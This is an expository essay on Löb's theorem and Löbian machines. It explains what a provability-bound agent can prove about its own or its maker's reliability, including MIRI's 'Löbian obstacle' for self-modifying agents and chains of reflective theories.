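# Löbian Machines and Their Makers: What Löb's Theorem Lets a Computable Agent Conclude About Its Creator

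## Löbian machines and Löb's theorem

A Löbian machine is a computer program that believes only what it can prove and that can prove enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Suppose a user asks such a program whether it can trust its makers, who may know more mathematics, own faster hardware and be able to turn it off. The program can rely only on its axioms, its rules of inference and what follows from them, not on hunches about the makers' character. It will answer yes if it finds a proof that it can trust them and no if it finds a proof that it can't. Otherwise it will keep searching without answering.

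In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits what programs of this kind can prove about their own reliability. Its proof takes only twelve lines. People who start from this theorem disagree about what a reasoner that cannot prove its own reliability can conclude about someone who reasons at least as well.

### Belief as proof

A theorem-prover starts with a set of axioms that a program can recognise and applies fixed rules of inference to them. Left running, it can generate every proof in turn and print the last line of each. Bruno Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, counts a machine as believing p exactly when it asserts p, which for a theorem-prover means printing p. In this usage, "the machine believes p" describes the machine's output and implies nothing about an inner life. The two standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual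 axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers together with induction, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which can express and prove nearly all of mathematics. Strictly, these are theories and not machines, but each has a program that lists its theorems, and Marchal (2005), in *Re: Lobian Machine*, a mailing-list message, identifies the theory with that program.

This picture is idealised. In *Forever Undecided*, a book that teaches incompleteness through logic puzzles, Raymond Smullyan (1987) remarks that a reasoner who believes every tautology would need something like immortality, since there are infinitely many of them. Smullyan therefore takes "believes" to mean "will believe sooner or later". Similarly, a theorem-prover proves p if p appears anywhere in its endless output, even if that takes more steps than could be completed in the lifetime of the universe.

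A program that works only with numbers must treat proofs as numbers to reason about them. Kurt Gödel showed how in 1931. He gave each symbol a number, combined the numbers of the symbols in a sentence into one number for the sentence, and did the same for the sentences in a proof. Any scheme will do if a program can translate in both directions. Whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m is then a question of arithmetic, which a program can settle by checking the proof line by line. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a university logic text, states that the machine needs a formula PRF(n, m) such that the machine proves PRF(n, m) whenever n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and proves the negation of PRF(n, m) otherwise. Even very weak theories of arithmetic contain such a formula.

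The statement "there is a number y such that PRF(y, m)" then expresses that the sentence with code m is provable. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □p, where p is the sentence with code m, and read it as "the machine can prove p". If □p is true, a long enough search will find the proof, but if it is false, the search may never end.

The box in □p applies to the code number of p, not to p itself, which is easy to forget once the notation becomes familiar. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an illustrated introduction, lists things that students must learn to distinguish, including X, the truth of X, the quotation of X and a proof of X. When a machine proves something about □p, it is reasoning about a description of itself from the outside. Marchal compares this to a patient discussing a description of their own body with a surgeon.

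### Three conditions and a fixed point

Löb's proof uses very little about how the box works inside. It needs only three conditions, which go back to a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and which Löb later tidied up:

- D1. If the machine proves p, then it proves □p.
- D2. The machine proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- D3. The machine proves □p → □□p.

D1 holds because a proof of p has some code number n, and the machine can check that n codes a proof of p and conclude that such a number exists. D2 holds because writing a proof of p → q and a proof of p one after the other, then adding q as a last line, gives a proof of q, and arithmetic is strong enough to show that this always works. D3 takes the most work because the machine has to carry out the argument for D1 by itself. *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full verification for PA at about a dozen pages.

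Smullyan describes the same conditions as stages of self-awareness. A type 1 reasoner believes all tautologies and believes q whenever it believes both p and p → q. A type 2 reasoner also believes that its beliefs are closed under this rule (D2). A type 3 reasoner is also "normal", meaning that whenever it believes p, it believes that it believes p (D1). A type 4 reasoner also believes that it is normal (D3). Type 4 is the last stage because, as Smullyan shows, a type 4 reasoner already believes everything that defines type 4, so adding that awareness would not produce a new type.

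The remaining ingredient is a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma provides it: for any property P that the machine's language can express, there is a sentence k such that the machine proves

k ↔ P(the code of k).

Marchal illustrates the construction with the property of being odd, and the version here is slightly simplified. Let sub(x) be the code of the sentence formed by taking the formula with code x and replacing its variable with the number x. A program can compute sub, so the machine can reason about it. Let T(x) be the formula "sub(x) is odd", let m be the code of T(x), and let k be the sentence T(m), which is "sub(m) is odd". The formula with code m is T(x), so sub(m) is the code of T(m), which is k. The machine can follow every step of this, so it proves that k holds if and only if the code of k is odd. The same argument works for any other expressible property.

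In Smullyan's puzzles, self-reference arises on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A visitor who accepts the island's rules must then believe k ↔ ¬□k, where k means that the native is a knight and □k means that the visitor believes k. A human visitor can avoid this belief by doubting the rules, but a machine with enough arithmetic can't, because an equivalence of this form follows from its own axioms.

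### The proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a machine proves □p → p ("if I can prove p, then p is true"), then it proves p.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code is provable, then p". This gives a sentence k that the machine proves equivalent to □k → p. The machine proves each line below.

1. k ↔ (□k → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. k → (□k → p), from line 1.
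3. □(k → (□k → p)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □k → □(□k → p), from line 3 by D2.
5. □k → (□□k → □p), from line 4 by D2.
6. □k → □□k, by D3.
7. □k → □p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □p → p, by assumption.
9. □k → p, from lines 7 and 8.
10. k, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □k, from line 10 by D1.
12. p, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument up to line 7 works for any sentence p, even a false one, and lets the machine show that a proof of k would give it a proof of p. Only line 8 uses the assumption, to get from "p would be provable" to "p would be true". Line 9 then gives k, because the two are equivalent.

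The reasoning resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what S states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument would prove any claim. Replacing "true" with "provable" in S blocks it, because the machine can't in general infer that a sentence is true from its being provable. But if the machine can already prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for a particular p, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove p.

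Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb showed that it is, although the equivalence alone seems to allow H to be either provable and true or unprovable and false. Since the machine proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

The converse of the theorem is trivial. A machine that proves p also proves "if □p then p", because p implies any conditional whose conclusion is p. A machine can therefore prove its own reliability for exactly those sentences it proves anyway. It can never certify in advance that any proof it might find of an open question would be correct.

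A machine that meets the three conditions can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, as the single formula

□(□p → p) → □p.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* derives the formula □(□p → p) → □p, which we can call S, by applying Löb's theorem to S itself. It is enough for the machine to prove □S → S. By D2, □S gives □□(□p → p) → □□p. By D3, □(□p → p) gives □□(□p → p), so together they give □□p. By D2 again, □(□p → p) also gives □□p → □p, so □p follows. This establishes □S → S, and S follows by Löb's theorem.

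Little of this argument depends on the box meaning "provable". In a project memo from Saarland University, Bailitis lists the three conditions and the existence of the fixed point as four axioms and notes that Löb's theorem follows for any operation on formulas that obeys them. A first version of that proof exists in the proof assistant Coq. So the theorem still applies if a designer replaces "proves" with "accepts" or "is committed to", provided the new notion satisfies the same axioms. The three conditions do not guarantee that the box means anything interesting, since even the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies them.

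### What a machine cannot prove about its own consistency

A machine is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", then consistency is the statement ¬□⊥, which by elementary logic is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. This has the form □p → p with ⊥ in place of p, so if the machine proves it, then by Löb's theorem the machine also proves ⊥. Hence a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Gödel reached by another route more than twenty years before Löb.

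Substituting ⊥ into the formula version of Löb's theorem gives a sentence the machine itself can prove: ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, or "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am consistent". Marchal emphasizes this result. A machine that proves only true sentences will never answer whether it is consistent, because it cannot prove that it is, and "I am inconsistent" would be false. But it will eventually print the conditional above, which explains why it never answers yes.

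PA's failure to prove its own consistency casts no doubt on PA. Smullyan points out that an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof that it is consistent would be no evidence that it is. He compares relying on such a proof to trusting someone because they claim to be always truthful. Mathematicians do prove PA consistent, using means that go beyond PA.

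### The name "Löbian machine"

Marchal (2004) calls a machine of type 4 "modest", or Löbian, if it believes every sentence of the form □(□p → p) → □p. A type 4 machine with enough arithmetic meets this condition automatically, because the diagonal lemma supplies the fixed points that the derivation above needs. PA and ZF are both Löbian. In the 2005 message, Marchal describes Löbian machines more loosely as those "sufficiently rich" to prove Gödel's and Löb's theorems about themselves, and introduces the label with the words "I call such", which suggests that Marchal coined it. When a reader of the list asked where to look the term up, Marchal (2006) suggested Löb's original paper, Smullyan, a standard logic textbook and the 2004 paper.

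The vocabulary around the label is older. "Type 4" comes from Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* and his 1986 conference paper on self-aware reasoners, *Logicians who reason about themselves*. In 2004 Marchal credited "modest" to the logician Rohit Parikh, and a year later to Smullyan and Parikh together. A modest reasoner believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only where it already believes p. Smullyan and Marchal differ slightly in their terminology, which can confuse someone reading both. For Smullyan, modesty is a fact about which beliefs a reasoner has, and a type 4 reasoner that also believes itself modest is of "type G". Marchal's Löbian machine is Smullyan's type G reasoner. The letter matches the logic G, which Robert Solovay proved in 1976 to capture everything a sound machine can prove about its own provability. A companion logic, G*, captures what is true about that provability.

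### Consistency, soundness and truth

The conditions so far do not require the sentences a Löbian machine proves to be true. Truth is a property of sentences, and "there are infinitely many primes" is true whether or not any machine ever prints it. Soundness and consistency are properties of machines. A machine is sound if every sentence it proves is true. Consistency is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the machine never contradict itself. Every sound machine is consistent, since a contradiction is false, but a consistent machine can be unsound.

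Adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA, for example, gives a machine that meets all three conditions and is therefore Löbian. If PA is consistent, so is this machine, because deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The machine nevertheless proves, wrongly, that it is inconsistent. For each particular number, it can prove that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, but it also proves that some number does.

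Smullyan illustrates this kind of failure with a story. In a universe with infinitely many banks, someone receives a cheque marked "payable at some bank". Every bank refuses it, but the holder can never prove the cheque bad, because after any number of refusals there are more banks to try. A machine or a maker can be wrong in this way forever without contradicting itself, so evidence of consistency is much weaker than evidence of soundness.

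Consistency and soundness also differ in how a machine can state them. Consistency is one sentence, ¬□⊥. Soundness would be one sentence if the machine could write "every sentence I prove is true", but no consistent machine of this kind can define truth for its own language. It can instead express soundness as a schema, a list with the entry □p → p for each sentence p. Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if it believes the whole schema about itself. If a Löbian machine is conceited, Löb's theorem applies to every entry, and the machine proves every sentence in its language. If the machine is sound, every entry is true, but it cannot prove them all.

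### Three ways to be more powerful

People describe a maker as more powerful than a machine in at least three senses, and Löb's theorem bears on them very differently.

A maker may prove more than its machine does. ZF proves everything about whole numbers that PA proves, and more, including that PA is consistent. This is strength in the logician's sense, the sense that Löb's theorem and its relatives directly concern, because it changes which sentences the maker's box is true of.

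A maker may compute faster than the machine it makes. Church's thesis, in Marchal's version, implies that all universal digital machines can simulate one another exactly if one ignores the time they take. Provability doesn't depend on time either, since □p means only that a proof of p exists, however long it is. A copy of PA that runs a million times faster therefore proves exactly the same sentences, and the original is no better able to prove the copy sound than to prove itself sound. Speed does matter in practice, but the slower party has to trust the faster one only when it receives results without proofs, because it can check proofs line by line.

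A maker may instead have more control over events, including the machine's inputs, hardware, copies and continued existence. Marchal's 2004 paper contains an extreme case. If minds are computations, a person inside a sufficiently accurate simulation could not tell it from reality, at least for some finite time, and whoever ran the simulation would decide everything the person took for evidence. This kind of control requires no mathematical talent. Someone who rents a server to run a ZF prover controls the prover completely, but calculates far more slowly than it does and may never have heard of set theory. They can replace the prover's axioms but cannot change what follows from a given set of axioms.

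### Trusting a maker's proofs and believing in its good will

"Trust" is also ambiguous. Let U be the maker, or whatever prover represents the maker's reasoning, and write □_U p for "U can prove p". Blanket trust in U means accepting □_U p → p for every sentence p. A machine with blanket trust can adopt any theorem of U's without examining the proof. If U is the machine itself, blanket trust is conceit and makes the machine inconsistent. If U is a different prover, the outcome depends on how U's axioms compare with the machine's.

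A benevolence claim is a single sentence, b, stating that the maker's conduct serves the machine's stated good. Its truth depends on what the maker does, not on the maker's theorems. Suppose a program's stated good is that its backups survive. An owner who never makes a mathematical error might still delete the backups to save money, in which case blanket trust would be correct and b false. Another owner might guard them carefully while believing a false theorem about primes, which would make b true and blanket trust incorrect. Blanket trust supports b only when U proves b. A machine with blanket trust in U that learns of this proof can conclude b in one step, but the maker's testimony to its own good will is then exactly as reliable as the trust the machine already had.

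The language of PA has no terms for makers, backups or good. To state b, someone has to either add vocabulary and axioms to the machine, or describe the maker as a program and the machine's good as a condition on what that program does. The value of a proof of b depends largely on that description. For example, a machine could correctly prove that the maker's program never issues the delete command, and the maker could still remove the disks by hand.

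Löb's theorem prevents a consistent machine from proving its own consistency, but it does not prevent the machine from proving b. Suppose an engineer, to be careful, leaves b out of the axioms and adds only the conditional □b → b: "if I ever prove that my maker is benevolent, then my maker is benevolent". By Löb's theorem, the machine now proves b outright. Marchal makes the same point with Santa Claus in the 2005 message, and Smullyan uses it in stories where a belief helps to make itself true.

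The engineer's mistake depends on the box referring to the machine with the new axiom included. Line 11 of the proof above, which goes from the machine's having proved k to its proving □k, is valid only on that reading. If the box refers to the machine before the change, line 11 fails because the enlarged machine may prove k when the old one does not, and b need not follow. An engineer can therefore add the conditional without getting the conclusion, provided the conditional is about the earlier version of the machine.

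## The view that a machine cannot prove a stronger maker reliable

A machine that proves the soundness schema for itself is inconsistent, but that leaves open whether it can prove the schema for another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question for programs that rewrite themselves in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Such a program in effect builds another agent and hands control to it, so it needs some reason to expect that the new agent will behave well. They call an agent's design "tiling" if the agent approves the construction of others very like itself, by analogy with floor tiles of the same shape that fit side by side.

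### An agent that acts only on proofs

In the simplest version of their model, an agent has a goal G, a list of possible actions and a theory T. It takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which is harmless by assumption. One possible action is to switch on a second agent with the same design and goal, which looks for proofs in a theory U.

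Suppose the goal is that a set of backups survives, and the first agent (the builder) is considering whether to put a successor in charge of them on a faster server. The builder can read the successor's code. Write does(a) for "the successor takes action a". The code contains a proof check, so the builder can prove, for every action a:

1. does(a) → □_U(does(a) → G).

In words, the successor takes an action only if U proves that the action achieves the goal. But before the builder may switch the successor on, it has to prove something else:

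2. does(a) → G.

The difference is the box. Line 1 is about what U proves, and line 2 is about what happens to the backups. To get from one to the other, the builder needs

3. □_U(does(a) → G) → (does(a) → G).

Suppose the successor takes action a. By line 1, U proves that a achieves the goal, and by line 3 this is true, so the backups survive. Line 3 is the instance of the soundness schema for U for the sentence does(a) → G, and the builder needs such an instance for every action the successor could take.

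The builder could avoid all this by predicting the successor's actions and checking them itself, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deliberately exclude that. A successor is worth building because it is faster or cleverer, and a builder that could predict its every move would have little use for it. Their Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, lets the builder reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have had a proof". MIRI was worried about an extreme case. Its *New report* (2015), which announced a follow-up paper on the principle, gives as the motive that agents able to improve themselves may far surpass human intelligence.

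Suppose U is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, the builder can prove line 3 only for those actions for which it can already prove line 2. For each action, it would have to show either that the action is safe or that the successor will never take it, which is the work it wanted to hand over. The builder also cannot dismiss the bad actions as ones for which no proof exists, because it cannot prove that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, it would prove that erasing every disk preserves the backups, and the successor might find that proof and act on it. So the builder declines to switch on an exact copy of itself, although anyone who accepts T can see that the copy is as safe as the original. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

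*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes a more forgiving design that has the same difficulty. The agent has a default action for every observation. A component that the agent does not fully trust may propose a different action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Since the goal is now expected utility, the agent can be uncertain about its surroundings. But to approve a successor with this design, it must prove that whenever the successor's theory proves "this action is at least as good as the default", the action really is. If the agent and its successor use the same theory, Löb's theorem turns that into a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would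 make the default the worst possible policy.

One obvious objection, which Fallenstein and Soares concede, is that no real agent deals with the physical world by formal proof. They reply partly that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and partly that a version of the problem, which they call the procrastination paradox, appears without any logic. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, then on the next turn it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so leaving it alone is fine. Every later turn is exactly like this one, so the button is never pressed. An agent with blanket trust in its own future reasoning can turn this argument into a formal proof. An agent that uses ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) cannot, so it presses the button, and the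 same lack of trust that blocks harmless rewrites prevents a disastrous one in this case.

### The general result for a stronger maker

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a maker judging its creation, but their mathematics does not depend on which agent built the other. T is the theory of the judging agent and U is the theory of the agent being judged, so a machine deciding whether to leave a choice to its maker needs line 3 just as much as a builder does.

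The machine is in a worse practical position than a builder, though, because it cannot choose its maker's theory, while a builder can give its successor a weak one. A builder can also establish line 1 by reading its successor's code. For a maker, line 1 would mean that the maker acts only on proofs that the act serves the machine's stated good, which is probably false of a human maker and certainly hard to check. Even granting line 1, the machine cannot establish line 3 if it can verify that its maker is at least as strong as it is.

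Suppose that T proves that U extends T. That is, for every sentence p, T proves □_T p → □_U p. Suppose T also proves blanket trust in U. Then for any p, T proves each of these:

1. □_T p → □_U p, because U extends T.
2. □_U p → p, by blanket trust in U.
3. □_T p → p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. p, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Nothing about p was assumed, so T proves every sentence and is inconsistent.

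The derivation applies to each sentence separately, so it shows more than that blanket trust is inconsistent. The machine can prove "if my maker proves p, then p is true" only for those p it can prove without the maker. For example, unless it can prove the benevolence claim b unaided, it cannot prove that a proof of b by its maker would be correct. Taking p to be a contradiction shows that a consistent machine cannot even prove that its maker is consistent.

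The machine's failure to prove its maker reliable is not evidence that the maker is unreliable, just as PA's failure to prove its own consistency is no evidence against PA. The result also concerns only what the machine can prove from its existing axioms. A designer can add trust in the maker as a new axiom. Some writers also deny that trust requires a proof of soundness, as in the forum essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*.

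### Why two reasoners cannot certify each other

A machine and its maker may each have axioms that the other lacks, so that neither theory includes the other. Still, at most one of them can prove the other reliable, or even consistent.

Let T and S be theories with enough arithmetic, and suppose that each proves the other consistent. Then we can formalize the following argument in T.

1. S proves Con(T). There is a definite proof of this, and T can check it line by line.
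2. Suppose T is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. S can check that number too, so S proves that T is inconsistent.
3. In that case S proves both Con(T) and its negation, so S is inconsistent.
4. But S is consistent, as T proves by assumption.
5. So T is consistent.

T has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Swapping S and T shows the same for S. Only the second step is nontrivial. It is a two-prover variant of condition D3: if T proves something, then S can prove that T proves it.

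Adding more parties does not change this result. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that consistent theories cannot form a circle in which each proves the next consistent, because the first could combine the proofs into a proof of its own consistency. Such a circle would form if a machine certified an auditor, who certified the maker, who certified the machine. The same limit applies to proofs of soundness, because proving a theory sound also proves it consistent.

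### Peano arithmetic and set theory

A stronger machine can often prove a weaker owner reliable, and ZF and PA are the standard example. ZF can treat the whole numbers as a single set and define which sentences of arithmetic are true of that set. A consistent machine cannot define truth for its own language, but the language of arithmetic is only a small part of what ZF can express, so this definition is allowed. ZF then proves that PA's axioms are true and that PA's rules of inference preserve truth. From this it proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of PA is true. A ZF machine whose owner reasons in PA can therefore prove the whole soundness schema for its owner's arithmetic.

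PA, however, cannot prove ZF consistent. The general result applies because PA can verify that ZF proves (a translation of) everything PA proves. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the textbook that contains *The Unprovability of Consistency*, gives a shorter argument. ZFC proves everything PA proves, so if PA proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency. The textbook also has an exercise on why a consistency proof for ZFC in some stronger theory would hardly reassure a sceptic. The same applies to ZF's proof that PA is consistent, since someone who seriously doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt ZF.

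PA can, however, prove that some reasoning like its own is reliable. It has infinitely many axioms because it needs a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express. For any finite set F of these axioms, PA proves □_F p → p for every sentence p. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) calls a theory reflexive if it proves each of its finite parts consistent, and gives PA as an example.

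The proof depends on partial truth definitions. For any fixed limit on how deeply a sentence may nest "for every number" and "there is a number", some formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences within that limit. Because F has finitely many axioms, we can choose a limit high enough to cover all of them and p. PA proves that the axioms in F are true in this restricted sense. It also proves that any derivation of p from F can be rearranged so that every line stays within the limit, and it proves by induction on the lines that each is true. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) also relies on partial truth definitions and a finite set of axioms, for a related family of theories.

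PA proves each finite part of itself consistent, but this doesn't get around Gödel's theorem. Every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so if PA is inconsistent, some finite part of it is too. But PA has a separate consistency proof for each part, one for the first ten axioms, another for the first eleven, and so on. A proof that PA is consistent would have to establish the single sentence "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent", and no finite proof can go through infinitely many cases one by one. PA does prove that, for every n, it can prove the nth case. Concluding from this that every case is true would require the soundness schema for PA, which PA doesn't have.

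A PA machine can prove a maker reliable if the maker uses only a fixed, finite list of PA's axioms, however long, but not if the maker is free to use all of PA's axioms.

A theory can prove another theory consistent without being stronger than it, though the PA and ZF example may suggest otherwise. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, an explanatory web page, calls the contrary belief a misconception. Ordinary arithmetic with the single added axiom "ZFC is consistent" proves ZFC consistent in one line, yet it lacks nearly all of what ZFC can do. It isn't stronger than ZFC, and it isn't weaker in the logician's sense either, because ZFC does not prove the new axiom. A machine can thus prove the consistency of a maker who knows far more mathematics, provided the machine has the one relevant axiom that the maker lacks. The general result rules out only a proof of consistency for a maker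 whose theorems include all of the machine's own.

### Which makers a machine can vouch for

Neither speed nor control over hardware changes what a theory proves. A machine that reasons in ZF can therefore prove the soundness of a maker who reasons in PA, even if the maker is a billion times faster and controls its hardware, but it cannot prove the soundness of a maker who reasons in ZF, even one who works by hand.

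A maker may also be better informed. Suppose the maker has learned a fact f, perhaps that a certain disk is failing, which the machine has no way to observe. The maker now reasons from U together with f. Any derivation of p from U and f can be turned into a derivation of f → p from U alone. So if the machine can prove the soundness schema for U, it can also prove

f → (□_{U+f} p → p).

If the disk is failing, then whatever the maker concludes from that fact is true. The machine can certify all of the maker's reasoning in advance, but it has to settle whether f holds by a sensor reading or by relying on the maker's honesty. The maker's better information therefore doesn't prevent a proof of this kind.

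A machine can in this way prove a maker reliable even if the maker is faster, knows more facts, or has complete power over it, as long as it can prove the maker's underlying mathematics sound. It cannot do this for any maker who it can verify proves at least as much as it does. In practice, the makers it cannot prove reliable probably outnumber those it can, because people who install axioms in a theorem-prover usually think the axioms are true. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that someone who regards ZFC as sound is committed to its consistency, which ZFC cannot prove, then to the consistency of ZFC with that statement added, and so on without end. A maker who believes the machine's axioms for good reasons is therefore committed to more than the machine can prove.

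### A gap in the derivation

The first line of the general derivation requires a proof in T that U extends T. If the maker proves everything the machine proves, but the machine cannot prove this, the derivation cannot start.

This loophole is useless for an ordinary theory whose axioms the machine can list. Suppose T proves that U is consistent, and U includes T, whether or not T can prove that it does. Then U contains the same proof, so U proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Some number then codes a contradiction in U. T can prove that this number codes a contradiction, so T also proves that U is inconsistent, and T is inconsistent too. This takes the textbook's argument about PA and ZFC one step further.

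The loophole is real when the machine has a less direct description of its maker. Imagine a maker who runs through the proofs of PA in order and prints each conclusion, but skips any sentence that directly contradicts one already printed. This filter lets PA prove that the output never contains both a sentence and its negation. Because PA is in fact consistent, the filter never removes anything, and the maker prints exactly the theorems of PA. So PA can prove that this maker, who proves exactly as much as PA does, is free of contradiction. But PA cannot prove that the filter never removes anything, because that would prove PA's own consistency.

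Even here, the filter lets the machine prove only that its maker is consistent, not that everything the maker prints is true. Let k be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the filtered maker never prints k", and suppose PA also proved "if the maker prints k, then k". Then k would follow whether or not the maker prints it, so PA would prove k and the maker would print it. PA could confirm this by running the maker's program, so it would also refute k, a contradiction.

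The loophole is wider if the machine has no program for its maker and knows it only by a description, such as "whoever wrote my axioms". The arguments above all require T to be able to check what U proves, which it cannot do without the maker's program. The machine might then prove a statement of trust in its maker without contradicting itself, even if the maker is much stronger. But it would have little information about the maker to prove this from, so any such proof would depend on what someone chose to state about the maker in the machine's axioms.

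One could also build a machine that isn't Löbian. Willard's (2011) *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* studies consistent axiom systems that include their own consistency as an axiom. These systems give up some arithmetic. The best-known examples cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which makes the diagonal lemma unavailable. The general result doesn't cover a machine built on such a system, but that machine cannot prove PA reliable either.

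### A chain of trust that runs out

A builder can get past the obstacle by making its successor weaker. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest scheme, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each T(n+1) be Tn plus the soundness schema for Tn. An agent that uses T7 can prove the soundness schema for T6, so it can approve a successor that uses T6. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and cannot use this argument to approve a successor.

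Starting with a stronger theory doesn't help. The union of all these theories, usually written Tω, proves the soundness schema for every Tn. But an agent that uses Tω has to give its successor a particular Tn, perhaps the one numbered a billion, and n then falls by at least one with each rewrite. Mathematicians continue the series past Tω with the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line of agents eventually ends no matter which theory in the series the first agent uses.

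The agent also loses some mathematics at each step down. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) gives an exact example. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a weak theory that many logicians take as the formal version of David Hilbert's "finitist" mathematics. Adding the theory's own soundness schema, in the version that allows statements about an unspecified number n, gives precisely PA. If a PA agent hands over to a successor that uses primitive recursive arithmetic, it gives up every theorem that PA proves and the weaker theory doesn't.

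Goodstein sequences show the same loss one step higher. A sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. The terms usually become enormous, but they always reach 0 eventually. PA can prove this for any given starting number, and can prove that it can do so, but it cannot prove it for all starting numbers at once. The general statement follows immediately once the soundness schema for PA is added, so an agent with that schema can prove it, but the PA successor it approves cannot.

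Whether any choice of theories lets a line of agents, each writing the next, continue forever depends on how much each agent must prove about its successor. Łełyk and Walsh report a result of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. However, PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every member proves the next one consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states a theorem about a limited kind of soundness, which covers only claims of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, ...", where what follows is checkable. No program can list an endless sequence of theories that are sound in this sense and that each prove the next one sound in this sense. A line of programs in which each writes the next would be such a list, so it has to stop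 if all of them are sound and each proves the soundness schema for its successor.

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) prove a stronger result for theories that also cover sets of numbers. Under a more demanding notion of soundness, no endless descending sequence exists, whether or not a program could list it. Every sound theory of this kind therefore has an ordinal rank, and the rank drops each time one theory certifies another, as in the countdown from seven.

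Endless chains do exist if the theories are allowed to prove false statements. Łełyk and Walsh describe one due to Albert Visser, in which theory number n contains the soundness schema for theory number n + 1 as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. Every theory in the chain is consistent and proves the full schema for the next, but each also proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. Herreshoff found a similar chain, which became one of the proposed repairs to the agent model.

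No such limit applies to a machine trusting its maker, provided each machine is stronger than its maker. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post about a line of thesis advisors, suggests that the first advisor should assert only the theorems of some formal system and that each later advisor should accept the previous one by axiom. This is the series T0, T1, T2 read upwards, and it can continue forever. Every advisor in it can prove the soundness schema for all the earlier ones. A maker who wants its machine to do the same would have to build one that can prove more than the maker can.

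## The view that a machine cannot name its ultimate source

The makers in the previous section all had axioms, which a machine could in principle write down and compare with its own. Bruno Marchal asks about a source further back. He starts from mechanism, the hypothesis that a person would survive having any part of their body, including the brain, replaced by a sufficiently accurate digital substitute. He also assumes that statements about whole numbers are true or false regardless of what people think or what the physical universe is like. Any statement about what a program does, such as "this program eventually stops", translates into a statement about whole numbers. So if people are programs too, the truths of arithmetic cover the machine, its history and the programmer who wrote it. Marchal therefore gives arithmetical truth the role that religious writers give God. In the seminar abstract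 *Computationalism and Greek Theology*, Marchal (2006) announced that "theology" was the name he had found for his field after years of research.

The central claim is a theorem, though it sounds like mysticism. A consistent machine cannot define truth for its own language, so it cannot write a description that picks out its source, in Marchal's sense of the word. It therefore cannot even state that this source is benevolent, let alone prove it.

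### Two logics for one machine

The soundness schema, □p → p, is one of many patterns that give a statement about the machine for each sentence p. Robert Solovay's logic G contains the patterns for which the machine proves every such statement, and G* contains the patterns for which every such statement is true.

Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba's Secret*, a memoir of the research behind his doctoral thesis, gives three axioms for G on top of ordinary propositional logic:

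- K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- 4: □A → □□A
- L: □(□A → A) → □A

Axioms K and 4 express the conditions D2 and D3, and L is Löb's theorem written as a formula. G has two rules. Modus ponens gives B from A and A → B, and necessitation gives □A from A. Axiom 4 is included for convenience, since it follows from the other axioms and the rules.

G* starts from all the theorems of G and adds one axiom:

- T: □A → A

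Its only rule is modus ponens. Without necessitation, it cannot derive all of G's theorems from G's axioms, so it has to start from the theorems.

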